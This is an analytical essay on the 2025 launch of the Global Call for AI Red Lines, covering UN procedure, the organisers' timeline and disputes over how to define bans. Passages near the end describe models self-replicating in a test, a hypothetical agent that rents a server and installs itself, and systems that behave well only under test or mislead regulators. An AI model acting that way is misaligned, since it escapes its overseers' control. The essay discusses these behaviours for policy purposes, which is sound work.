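# Launching the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the 2025 UN General Assembly

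## The call, its organisers and the UN bodies it was aimed at

The Global Call for AI Red Lines is a public statement that asks governments to agree, by the end of 2026, on things AI systems must never do and things nobody may use them for. Three non-profit organisations launched it in New York on 22 September 2025, as national leaders and ministers arrived for the high-level week of the UN General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states. The journalist and Nobel Peace laureate Maria Ressa announced it that morning at a meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. The organisers' press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025), reports more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations among the signatories.

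### What the call asks for

The statement is four short paragraphs long. It lists harms that worry the signatories, including engineered pandemics, widespread disinformation, manipulation of children, mass unemployment and a growing difficulty in keeping human control. Its only request is for an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The agreement would build on existing international frameworks and companies' existing promises, and would hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds. The organisers leave the choice of red lines to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

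The campaign defines a red line as a prohibition on an AI use or behaviour too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable unless they adequately mitigated it. A company can keep that pledge by adding safeguards and carrying on. A red line makes no such exception for mitigated risks, although some of the campaign's examples include a condition in the description of the forbidden act.

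A *use red line* limits what people may do with AI. For example, a ban on mass surveillance of public spaces forbids police forces and companies from using AI for that purpose, even if the software is capable of it. A *behaviour red line* limits what the AI system itself may do, whoever is using it. The campaign's example is self-replication, where the system copies itself without explicit human authorisation.

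A state can enforce a ban on surveillance as it does most bans, by finding and penalising offenders, but this works badly for an AI system that has already copied itself out of reach. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that accompanied the call, therefore proposes a heavier burden for behaviour red lines. Before release, the developer would have to show with high confidence that the system will not cross the line, even when a user tells it to. The essay concedes that developers probably cannot show this yet for many systems built on large language models. It argues that they should then build their systems differently, much as a nuclear operator has to meet a failure limit whether or not it knows how to.

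The statement also does not name an enforcer. In the campaign website's FAQ, which they have updated since the launch, the organisers outline a system with several layers. A treaty would harmonise the rules so that companies could not move to a laxer country. National regulators would license advanced systems, order safety audits and punish violations. An international technical body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check compliance independently.

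None of that could plausibly exist by December 2026, and on the website the organisers describe a more modest goal. By the end of that year, either the General Assembly would take up a resolution that welcomes a set of red lines and invites negotiations, or a group of willing states would issue a joint ministerial statement opening negotiations on a binding treaty. Either outcome would only begin the process, while a reader of the call's statement alone would expect a working agreement with enforcement already in place. Whether governments met the deadline therefore depends on which standard is used, and the website's is much easier to meet.

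### The organisers

The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) is an independent non-profit in Paris that does technical research and advises policymakers on major AI risks. The Future Society, also an independent non-profit, was founded in 2014 and advises governments in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere on AI governance. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Its researchers work on AI systems that could be mathematically proven to align with human preferences. Twenty partner organisations supported the three at the launch.

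CeSIA and The Future Society now manage the campaign. Its website lists Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's executive director, and Niki Iliadis, who directs The Future Society's work on global AI governance, as lead organisers. The site no longer lists the Berkeley centre as a manager but still lists the centre's executive director, Mark Nitzberg, as an organiser.

### How high-level week works

None of these organisations has a seat at the UN, which is a serious handicap during high-level week because the week is for delegations, the officials who speak and vote for a government. Each delegation has credentials signed by its head of state, head of government or foreign minister, and even a well-known former president without them is a guest.

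Most of the time in the Assembly Hall goes to the general debate, in which leaders deliver national speeches one after another rather than debating. In 2025 it ran from 23 to 27 September and again on the 29th, from nine in the morning to nine at night, with a voluntary limit of 15 minutes a speech, according to the United Nations' *Arrangements for the high-level meetings and the general debate* (2025), a note UN staff prepared for delegations. Heads of state speak first, then heads of government, then ministers, except that the United States, as host, always speaks second (Al-Monitor, 2025). IISD, a research institute that reports on UN meetings, counted 189 speakers that year, including 124 heads of state or government. There is an official theme, but leaders talk about what they like. A sentence on AI red lines in one of these speeches would put a government's position on the record in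 front of every other government.

Alongside the debate, the Assembly holds special high-level meetings, each on a single subject, that admit a few outsiders. For the 2025 meeting on women's rights, the Assembly's President was to choose a speaker from civil society and a young woman leader, in consultation with member states. Governments then had three minutes each. The meeting on noncommunicable diseases was due to approve a political declaration, whose wording governments had to settle in advance, while the meeting on youth was to end only in a summary by the President. The anniversary meeting on 22 September, where Ressa spoke, was scheduled for one hour.

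The Security Council, the UN's 15-member body for peace and security, sets its own programme separately from the General Assembly. On 24 September 2025 it held an open debate on what AI means for international peace and security. States outside the Council can also speak in open debates. The General Assembly held its own meeting on AI governance on 25 September. *The artificial intelligence we want*, published by UNRIC, the UN's regional information centre for Western Europe, covers both meetings.

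Side events, which are panels and discussions held alongside the official programme, have the least formal standing. Nothing said at them becomes part of the Assembly's proceedings. UN staff schedule the ones that member states request, and the Assembly has invited governments and UN agencies to pledge to hold fewer. An outside group generally needs a government or a UN agency to host its event in the UN building.

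From 22 to 29 September 2025, the United Nations suspended the ordinary passes that non-governmental organisations use to enter its headquarters. For the general debate, staff were to hand out a limited number of half-day passes nearby, first come, first served, to one representative per organisation. People invited to a particular event could get a pass for it.

Even a campaigner who reached the Assembly Hall could not have put the call to a vote. Under the United Nations' *Guidelines for the preparation, co-sponsorship and submission of proposals*, only delegations of member states can upload a draft resolution to the UN's online portal and invite others to co-sponsor it. They have usually negotiated the wording among themselves by then. The Assembly needs five working days' notice, and under the UN General Assembly's *Rules of Procedure* every delegation should normally have the text by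 the day before the meeting. Each member state has one vote. Most subjects need a simple majority, but recommendations on international peace and security need two thirds.

The organisers could have written a draft resolution and given it to a friendly ambassador, but it would have had no formal status until that ambassador's government chose to sponsor it. Even if the Assembly had adopted it, the resolution would have met only part of the demand, because General Assembly resolutions are non-binding recommendations. The enforcement the call asks for would require a treaty, national laws, or both.

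### The Dialogue and the Scientific Panel

On their website, the organisers suggest roles for two new UN bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could publish a brief on which red lines are clear and verifiable. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance could then consult scientists, companies and civil society, and record a set of red lines in an outcome document in July 2026. How realistic this was depends on what governments had authorised the two bodies to do.

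Both UN bodies go back to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy that member states adopted in September 2024 as an annex to a wider declaration, the Pact for the Future. Paragraph 56 of the Compact, which ITU's *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* reproduces, contains the commitment to create them. Delegations worked out the details from January to August 2025. The UN General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August, less than four weeks before the launch of the call.

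The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their countries. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call for candidates, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff are ineligible, and candidates must disclose any conflicts of interest. The Panel assesses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It issues one summary report a year and can also issue thematic briefs.

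A brief on red lines would fit that format, but the Assembly called for the annual report, briefs included, to be "non-prescriptive". The Panel can describe how likely a system is to escape control, or how well a test detects dangerous abilities, but it has no mandate to tell governments what to prohibit. It also started late for a campaign with a 2026 deadline. The Assembly appointed the Panel's members only in February of that year, by a recorded vote that the United States requested, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The UN Information Center in Washington gives their term as 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029.

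The Dialogue is a yearly conference of up to two days, open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Ministers speak in a separate segment, the Panel presents its report, and thematic discussions follow. It alternates between Geneva and New York. After the launch meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, the first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, as CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* records. The second is due in New York in 2027.

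At the launch meeting, General Assembly President Annalena Baerbock (2025) described the objective as giving every country, large or small, a voice in shaping the technology (*Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*). The resolution's list of topics reflects the same aim. It includes safe and trustworthy AI, human oversight, skills and computing power for developing countries, human rights, open-source software and the compatibility of national rules, but not prohibitions. A delegation could raise red lines under safety or oversight, but no one is obliged to discuss them.

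At the end of each Dialogue, its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary. Governments do not negotiate or vote on it, so a red line could appear there without any government having accepted it. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue are also to hold consultations among governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. The first conclusions that governments themselves agree on through the Dialogue are therefore due after the call's deadline.

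The UN General Assembly confined the resolution, the Panel and the Dialogue to the non-military domain. Delegations first wrote this limit explicitly into the draft of 24 June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. UNRIC lists autonomous weapons among the threats the Panel will warn about, which is hard to reconcile with the text. The campaign's examples of possible red lines include bans on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons and on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Governments that wanted either ban would have to pursue it elsewhere, for instance in the Security Council or in arms control talks.

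## Choosing the date and the deadline

### Why the organisers launched in high-level week

The organisers have said little in public about why they chose this week. They write on the Global Call for AI Red Lines website that they launched ahead of the Assembly's 80th session to encourage diplomatic action towards agreements on red lines. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report on a closed-door session in London in December 2025, adds only that the signatories came together ahead of the Assembly to address governments. Neither source explains why the General Assembly suited the call better than another meeting of governments.

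Any further reasons have to be inferred from the calendar. The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue on 26 August, 27 days before the launch. The resolution also set the Dialogue's opening meeting for high-level week, so anyone following the subject knew about a month ahead that governments would be discussing AI in New York. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*, a news story from that week, noted that the call came soon after the creation of the two new bodies. The week also offered an audience. AI Safety Connect, now one of the call's signatories, planned to introduce the call at a gathering of about 100 people from governments, UN agencies, AI companies and universities, according to Electronics Media.

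The resolution is unlikely to have prompted the campaign, though, because 27 days is too short to recruit 200 prominent signatories. One of the organisers has recalled that some of the team expected to finish within ten days of the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The same organiser had expected it to take longer, but still underestimated the time by about a factor of ten. The launch came 223 days after the summit closed. High-level week seems to have been the best date left in 2025 once the work had overrun, and probably not the original plan.

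| Date | Event | Days from launch |
|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | General Assembly resolution on the Panel and the Dialogue | −27 |
| 22 September 2025 | Launch of the call | 0 |
| 24 September 2025 | Security Council debate on AI | 2 |
| 25 September 2025 | Launch meeting of the Dialogue, New York | 3 |
| 19–20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit, India | 150 |
| 6–7 July 2026 | First full Dialogue, Geneva | 287 |
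| September 2026 | High-level week of the next General Assembly | about 365 |
| 31 December 2026 | The call's deadline | 465 |

### The planned route to an agreement

In practice, some of the five pathways the organisers published depended on others, although the organisers called them complementary, which suggests that governments could start on any of them.

One was a coalition of willing states, possibly drawn from the G7's Hiroshima AI process, which had already produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The coalition would carry the idea of red lines into the G7, the G20 and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. It needed a government willing to lead, but the organisers named none. It also needed sympathetic hosts. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, but the United States was due to host the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, the last big leaders' meeting before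 the deadline. At the Security Council two days after the launch, the United States had strongly opposed every multilateral initiative on AI governance, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

A coalition could have gone ahead without the United States. The organisers point to the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, which middle powers and campaigners achieved without the largest military powers. The comparison works better for use red lines than for behaviour red lines. A country that gives up landmines has fewer of them whatever its neighbours do, but a ban on self-replicating AI protects its members much less if a system can copy itself from a data centre in a country that never joined, and several leading developers are American.

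The second pathway was the Scientific Panel's brief on red lines, to which the OECD would contribute. No government could order it, since the resolution lets the Panel issue thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". The timing was a bigger problem. The organisers wanted states to build on this groundwork at the India summit in February 2026, but the Panel's members began their terms on 12 February, a week before the summit's opening date in The Future Society's calendar. The organisers could not have known that date in September 2025, because the resolution asked only for appointments "in a time-bound manner". But they had left 150 days for the UN to recruit 40 scientists, for the Assembly to appoint them and for the scientists to agree on a text. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) discusses a later thematic brief in which the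 Panel described the risks of misaligned AI agents. That brief came as the Assembly opened in September 2026, after the India summit and the Geneva Dialogue.

At the summit in India, states were to endorse an initial set of red lines. They would turn the voluntary pledges companies had made in Seoul into shared risk thresholds, which each country could write into its regulations and public purchasing rules. For this to happen, the Indian hosts had to include red lines in the summit's programme and enough governments had to sign. The Dialogue would follow in July with a global consultation and an outcome document that defined the red lines.

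The last step was the General Assembly resolution or joint ministerial statement. The statement was much easier because it needed only the signatures of willing ministers, with no vote or UN body involved, while a resolution needed a sponsor and a majority. After Geneva, 177 days remained for either.

Supporters tended to describe these steps as a sequence. In the CIVICUS interview *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, Gabriel Wang of the civil society group AI4NGO outlines a process in which the Panel defines the red lines, states endorse them in India, a broader consultation follows in Geneva, and a resolution or statement comes last. This order leaves no room for delay, because if the brief came late, states in India would have nothing technical to endorse and the Geneva consultation would have to start from the beginning.

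### The argument over the end of 2026

The organisers defend the deadline on their website by citing research on biological misuse, deceptive behaviour and resistance to human control. They add that Anthropic rated the biological risk of its newest models as medium and OpenAI rated its own as high. They also cite expert forecasts, from a 2024 Google DeepMind evaluation, of when AI systems could replicate and spread across the internet on their own. The experts thought this possible as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027. An agreement at the end of 2026 would therefore come shortly before the median date but about a year after the earliest one.

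That is a good argument for hurrying, but the UN's recent record suggests that governments could not negotiate so fast. Member states committed to the Panel and the Dialogue on 22 September 2024. They then took 338 days to settle the terms, even though the Panel is not allowed to prescribe anything and the Dialogue takes no decisions. The campaign allowed 465 days for prohibitions with enforcement, which threaten far more interests.

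Some of the work is also slow for technical reasons. The OECD site's essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* argues that a red line needs a definition precise enough to test. Experts would identify clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. Self-replication might suit this approach because it involves identifiable actions. "Power-seeking" is much harder to define because it is unclear whether a system that asks for more computing power to finish a user's task would count. The essay suggests that an agreement could take the form of a framework convention, a treaty that sets out general duties and leaves the details to later agreements. Governments could conclude one sooner, but that would postpone the operational detail that the call requests by the end of 2026.

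Participants at one of the organisers' own events raised doubts about a quick treaty. The London session, which was meant to build on the call, took place 73 days after the launch, with 76 experts from 16 countries. According to The Future Society, participants broadly agreed that incremental steps through existing coalitions and laws were more practical than waiting for an ambitious treaty. They suggested writing red lines into procurement and sector rules, and drafting model laws for countries to adapt. They expected governments to avoid binding international limits while competing over AI. These views were the participants' own, given under a rule of anonymity, so they do not amount to a change in the campaign's policy.

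At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That timetable runs to November 2027, almost eleven months after the call's deadline, and the framework might not include any prohibitions.

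The end of 2026 was therefore a defensible deadline only for opening negotiations, which a few determined ministers could do by signing a statement. A tight deadline may still have helped to attract signatories and press coverage, but it also made the campaign's main demand likely to go unmet.

### Launching in Paris or India instead

By the ten-day estimate, a statement would have been ready around 21 February 2025, after the delegations had left Paris. Launching at the summit would have required the text and signatories even earlier. The realistic alternative to a September launch was therefore a statement in late February or March with fewer well-known signatories.

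That would have given the campaign about seven more months before the same deadline. The campaign could also have drawn on the summit's public consultation, in which, according to the OECD site's essay, thousands of citizens and experts prioritized clear and enforceable red lines. The largest gain would have been at the UN, where delegations were negotiating the terms of the Panel and the Dialogue until August. A public campaign with famous supporters could have pressed them for a negotiated outcome, or for a mandate that let the Panel recommend prohibitions. It could also have fought the exclusion of military AI, which delegations made explicit only in June. It might well have lost on all of these. But by 22 September the text was final, and the campaign had to plan around bodies it had played no public part in designing.

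But the mood in Paris did not favour a call for red lines. *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, by Tony Oweke, describes the summit as a turn away from safety and towards investment and adoption. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, previously negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Governments in that mood could easily have ignored a call with few signatories.

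The summit in India had the advantage of drawing governments, large technology companies and civil society to a meeting solely about AI, and the participants in London thought such summits were promising places to launch red lines on specific issues. But a launch there would have left only 315 days before the deadline. It would also have come too late to influence what governments did at the summit, since they generally negotiate declarations before they arrive. Launching in September gave the organisers 150 days to lobby for a line in whatever governments issued there.

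Oweke finds that summits mobilise attention and money but have struggled to turn high-level commitments into lasting, coordinated results. Their emphasis also changes with the host. Paris focused on investment and India on the priorities of developing countries, and early signs suggest that Switzerland will return to safety in 2027. A red line that governments endorsed at one summit could drop off the agenda at the next, whereas the General Assembly meets every year and can return to its own resolutions.

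For anyone who took the deadline seriously, September was a better launch date than the summit in India. An earlier launch would have given the campaign more influence over the UN bodies it meant to use, but it would probably have lacked most of the people who made governments and journalists pay attention.

### Whether the Dialogue could deliver what the plan needed

The plan required the Dialogue to define a set of red lines, but the Dialogue regularly produces only a co-chairs' summary, which governments do not negotiate. The co-chairs could have written that many speakers favoured a ban on self-replicating AI, and a friendly delegation could have used that wording in a draft resolution. This would have helped the campaign, but the delegation would still have had to win over the other governments one by one.

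Red lines were also an awkward fit for the Dialogue's subject. The UN General Assembly asked the Dialogue to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals and to close digital divides within and between countries. Many governments went to Geneva seeking computing power and training. The digest in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging, and red lines are not among them: AI's promise for development, the divides in capacity, human rights and the protection of children, and international cooperation.

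The UN's timetable for anything firmer runs well past 2026. The second Dialogue is due on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Its co-chairs, who are to seek common understandings among governments, took up their posts on 16 October 2026, 76 days before the call's deadline. Oweke expects the review of the Global Digital Compact between October 2027 and August 2028. Member states could then give the Dialogue a negotiated outcome, start work on an international legal instrument on AI, or decide that the two bodies have failed and close them.

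Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), published on 18 September, before the launch, predicted that the new bodies would be "mostly powerless", mainly because the UN was short of money, the United States and China were rivals, and neither body could enforce anything. The secretariat would apparently rely on voluntary funding, some of it from technology companies, which worried experts who wanted it to stay independent.

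Chatham House nevertheless advised governments to use the bodies for what they could do. The Dialogue is the world's most inclusive forum on AI, and norms that emerge from it can carry weight without being binding. Smaller groups of countries can also hold side talks there. Oweke's case rests on legitimacy. Many developing countries distrust rules that a few rich states wrote for everyone, and the UN is the only place where all of them can take part. This matters for a campaign that wants red lines to apply everywhere, because a ban drafted by the G7 alone would invite the objection that the countries furthest ahead were setting limits for the rest.

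These are good reasons to take part in the Dialogue, and a five-year campaign could have relied on them heavily. But norms and legitimacy build up slowly, and the call gave governments 465 days. The ministerial statement was the only planned step that depended on neither the UN's calendar nor a summit host's priorities, so it deserved more of the organisers' attention than its place near the end of the list suggests.

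The exclusion of military AI created a separate problem because it rules out the nuclear example and most of the ban on autonomous weapons, two of the ten possible red lines now on the website. An armed police drone is not obviously military, so it might still be open to discussion. AI that helps people build weapons of mass destruction and AI that attacks critical infrastructure are hard to classify as civilian or military. A chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen is a civilian product, and Chatham House asked how the new bodies would treat technology with both civilian and military uses. The other six examples, including self-replication, mass surveillance and the ability to shut a system down, are within scope.

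Guterres raised the same difficulty when he opened the Geneva meeting. He said of the boundary between civilian and military uses that "AI does not respect that line", and he called for a ban on "killer robots" although the forum had no mandate to discuss them (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). Civil society groups also called for prohibitions, including one on AI that uses lethal force, and asked the co-chairs to include them in the summary (CADE, *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*).

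The nuclear example was a particular loss because it was probably the easiest to agree on. The organisers note that the American and Chinese heads of state accepted in 2024 that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres raised the issue at the Security Council on 24 November 2026. In the same speech, he was still asking states to open negotiations on a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. Some participants in London saw the existing UN talks on those weapons as the main venue, while others feared that non-democratic states would stall or dilute them.

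The General Assembly handles military and civilian AI separately. The Panel and the Dialogue exclude military AI, while *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, an earlier Assembly resolution from the same session, expressly excludes civilian AI. Neither process could therefore produce the whole list of red lines. The Assembly could combine the two subjects in a new resolution, because the limit on the Panel and the Dialogue does not bind its later decisions. The sponsors would then have to persuade governments, probably two thirds of them, to merge subjects they had deliberately separated.

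## Writing a text that many could sign

The call grew out of a complaint about AI summits. Su Cizem, who worked at CeSIA at the time and is now an analyst at The Future Society, described the drafting in *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem*, an interview on the Into AI Safety podcast. After the Paris summit, the team wrote a statement asking for the next summit to focus on safety again, and many prominent people signed it. The team then wondered whether they could ask for something bigger than a change of agenda, and after a couple of months of discussion they settled on red lines.

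Cizem describes red lines as the "least common denominator", prohibitions so agreeable that hardly anyone objects. She also likes the image because people can point to a line, approach it and cross it. These two advantages conflict, because a line that people can point to needs a specific position, and wherever the drafters put it, they lose some supporters. In most of their choices, the organisers put keeping supporters ahead of being specific.

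### Loss of control instead of extinction

Some people work on AI safety because they think AI could kill everyone. The call's statement does not mention this, which disappointed several early readers. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie told them that the team had hesitated over the word "extinction" for a long time. The team left it out because it would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing.

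The statement warns instead that it will become increasingly difficult "to exert meaningful human control". Segerie argues that people would lose control before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, so an agreement that prevented loss of control would also prevent those outcomes. Advisers and early signatories had also told the team that policymakers and the public found loss of control more concrete.

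This left some ambiguity. Diplomats already know "meaningful human control" from the talks on autonomous weapons, where it refers to a person's say over the use of force. A reader familiar with those talks could easily miss that the phrase also concerns civilian systems that nobody can switch off. The organisers kept extinction out of the statement, but the accompanying material was blunter. The essay *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* mentions "a substantial risk of extinction", and in the press release Stuart Russell urged world powers to ensure that advanced AI is not the last event in human history.

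A year later, the word might have been less of an obstacle. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, warned the Human Rights Council of existential risk and called for red lines. But Türk was speaking for himself, while the organisers needed hundreds of people to accept the same sentence.

Some people found even the milder text too strong. Its second sentence begins "AI could soon far surpass human capabilities". In *AI red lines*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that he could not fully endorse "soon" and had a different view of what current models are doing. He signed anyway because he thought people had done too little about the risks.

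### Leaving out the red lines

Segerie has said that naming even one red line in the statement would have been "likely suicidal" for the campaign. The core team could not agree on wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. CeSIA has since illustrated the risk of a badly chosen line with GPT-2, a language model that is weak by today's standards but that OpenAI worried about releasing in 2019. A ban written in response to that worry might have covered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, which in hindsight would probably have been a mistake.

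The organisers put examples in the website's FAQ instead, and wrote there that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any of them. At the launch there were eight. Four were use red lines: no AI authority over nuclear launches, no weapons that kill people without meaningful human control, no mass surveillance or social scoring, and no AI that deceives users into thinking it is human. The FAQ classed the other four as behaviour red lines. They would prohibit:

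- the uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure through cyberattacks
- systems that help to develop weapons of mass destruction
- systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation
- systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control of them

Reporters noticed the gap at once. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* observed that governments would have to do the hard part of settling the details.

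Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, made the most thorough version of this criticism in an online exchange with Segerie. He had kept reading the statement, expecting to find a red line. He argued that replacing "red lines" with "good AI governance" would leave its meaning much the same, and that the definition on the website amounted to "laws about AI". The examples did not clarify the lines for him, since governments already use AI for mass surveillance, AI systems already impersonate people, and current models arguably already give some help with weapons. He also saw no natural threshold for self-replication, because models improve steadily on the relevant tests.

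To make the point, he invented three red lines in the same style, banning AI that threatens the jobs of a substantial fraction of the population, AI that communicates anything inaccurate, and AI that takes water from communities with shortages. He thought all three were terrible policies, but found nothing in the campaign's material that ruled them out. He expected trouble later, when signatories discovered they had agreed to very different things.

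Segerie replied that the call was narrower than Habryka claimed. It asks for an international agreement, for prohibitions rather than more safety testing, and for action against a list of named risks. He said the exact wording had to be worked out in a dedicated negotiation. He conceded that red lines on behaviour have a problematic grey area, but argued that a threshold can be useful without being natural, and that having one is what matters. Nuclear regulators, for example, accept a certain yearly chance of a catastrophe, perhaps one in 10,000, but could have picked a number ten times higher or lower.

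He is right that an arbitrary number can work, but it works in the nuclear industry because engineers can estimate how often a plant will fail. Nobody can yet make a comparable estimate for a large language model. Habryka's complaint also applies to a ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction, which sounds like the easiest red line to agree on. The World Economic Forum (2025) notes that such a ban is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and prior knowledge. For example, a trained chemist may be able to use a paragraph that would not help a novice.

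Segerie also said that a treaty would not need to contain the technical definitions, because an expert body could write them and update them as the science changed. This weakens his case for leaving the lines out of the statement. If a treaty can ban self-replication and leave the details to experts, a four-paragraph statement could have called for that ban and left the details to them too. His practical argument, that naming a line would have meant fewer signatures, is stronger.

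### The Beijing statement, which did name lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading scientists from China and the West, had earlier tried the other approach. Participants met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024 and agreed on the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It names five things that no AI system should do or be able to do: copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, unduly increase its power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of these.

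| | Beijing statement, 2024 | Global Call for AI Red Lines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories at launch | 24 experts | More than 200 individuals and 70 organisations |
| Gravest risk named | "Catastrophic or even existential risks" | Growing difficulty in keeping human control |
| Red lines named | Five | None |
| Enforcement | Registration of powerful models, international audits, market access only for countries that meet the standard | "Robust enforcement mechanisms" |
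| Who has to prove safety | Developers | Not specified |
| Deadline | None | End of 2026 |

The Beijing signatories included a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs and British government officials as well as scientists, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. Some people with diplomatic careers were therefore willing to sign a text that named specific red lines and used the word "existential". The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), adds that the scientists presented the lines to senior Chinese officials the next day and that the officials were enthusiastic.

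But two dozen people in one room, most of whom work on the subject, can agree on five lines much more easily than former presidents, economists and human rights groups can by email. The Beijing lines are not precise either, and the one on power depends largely on what counts as "unduly". But they did provide a starting point, because they gave government officials particular prohibitions to disagree with, whereas officials who read the call could only be for or against having some.

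Transformer pointed out that many people signed both statements, so the organisers had a list of red lines that some of their best-known supporters had already approved. They could have referred to it without adopting it. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* says that developers must show their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined" in Beijing. A similar phrase in the call would have answered much of Habryka's objection and still left the choice of red lines to negotiators. The call would probably have lost some signatories, though it's hard to believe it would have lost most of them.

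### What a ban on self-replication would have to define

The FAQ's example would ban building or releasing systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". This is one of the more promising candidates, but diplomats would still have to define at least four of its terms before inspectors could check compliance.

"Capable" is the most urgent. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available language models could make working copies of themselves in a test environment. If that counts as capable, developers had crossed the line before the campaign existed, and anyone who downloaded those models still has them. Segerie thinks such systems could not yet replicate at scale on the open internet, where they would have to find servers, pay for them and avoid removal. A rule based on that ability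 would set a much higher bar. It would also need an agreed test, and more realistic tests would be more dangerous to run.

The term "replicating" also needs limits. Cloud software routinely starts extra copies of a model when more users arrive, and one reader of the call pointed out that evolutionary algorithms, a long-established programming technique, work by copying and varying candidate solutions. No government wants to ban either. But a ban on exact copies alone would let a system train a nearly identical one. The Beijing statement covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

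The essay on the OECD's site recommends case studies, and these show where the difficulty lies. It is clearly acceptable for software to start a second copy of itself on its operator's own machines, and clearly unacceptable for a system to send its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a stranger's server without instructions. A harder case is an AI agent that is told to keep a website running at all costs, then rents another server and installs itself there.

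Whether the agent has broken the rule depends on what "explicit human authorization" means. The user authorised the goal but not the copy. Negotiators would have to decide whether approval must cover each copy, who may give it, and whether a criminal's approval counts. Under the FAQ's wording, someone who deliberately orders a system to spread across the internet has arguably authorised the copying.

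"Significantly improving" may be the hardest term to settle. One measure, in OpenAI's safety framework, is whether AI can produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keep doing so for several months. Anthropic has used another, which is whether effective training compute grows as much in one year as it did in two average years between 2018 and 2024. Effective compute combines computing power with better methods. Anthropic put its average growth at about 35-fold a year, so the threshold was 35 × 35, or roughly a thousandfold, in one year. A treaty would need a single measure, and inspectors would need access to company records to apply either of these.

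The Future Society reports that participants at the London session in December 2025 found it difficult to set a threshold that wasn't arbitrary, because AI systems already help train and improve other AI systems. Some proposed a simpler rule, an outright ban on systems that update their own weights in real time. Inspectors could check compliance more easily, but the ban would also outlaw harmless programs that learn as they run, and it would not cover a company that uses AI to build a separate, better model.

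Once the terms were settled, someone would still have to check compliance. Participants suggested that data centre operators keep logs and that developers make tamper-proof declarations about a system's abilities before release. They doubted that these measures would be enough, because a system might behave well only under test, or persuade a person to obtain resources for it. A narrow version of the ban that leaves out self-improvement looks feasible. It would prohibit any system from moving its weights, during agreed tests, to a computer outside the operator's control unless a named person has approved the transfer.

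### The missing line on superintelligence

The campaign relies on self-improvement to answer another objection. One reader asked why the examples did not include superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in every area. The reader worried that bans on particular acts might do little to restrain such a system, and that leaving it out would make the whole subject seem unserious to governments.

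Segerie answered that the aim is to stop the precursors of such a system, which is why there is a line on self-improvement. He thinks superintelligence itself is a blurry concept and that developers could well reach it gradually, with no obvious moment to stop.

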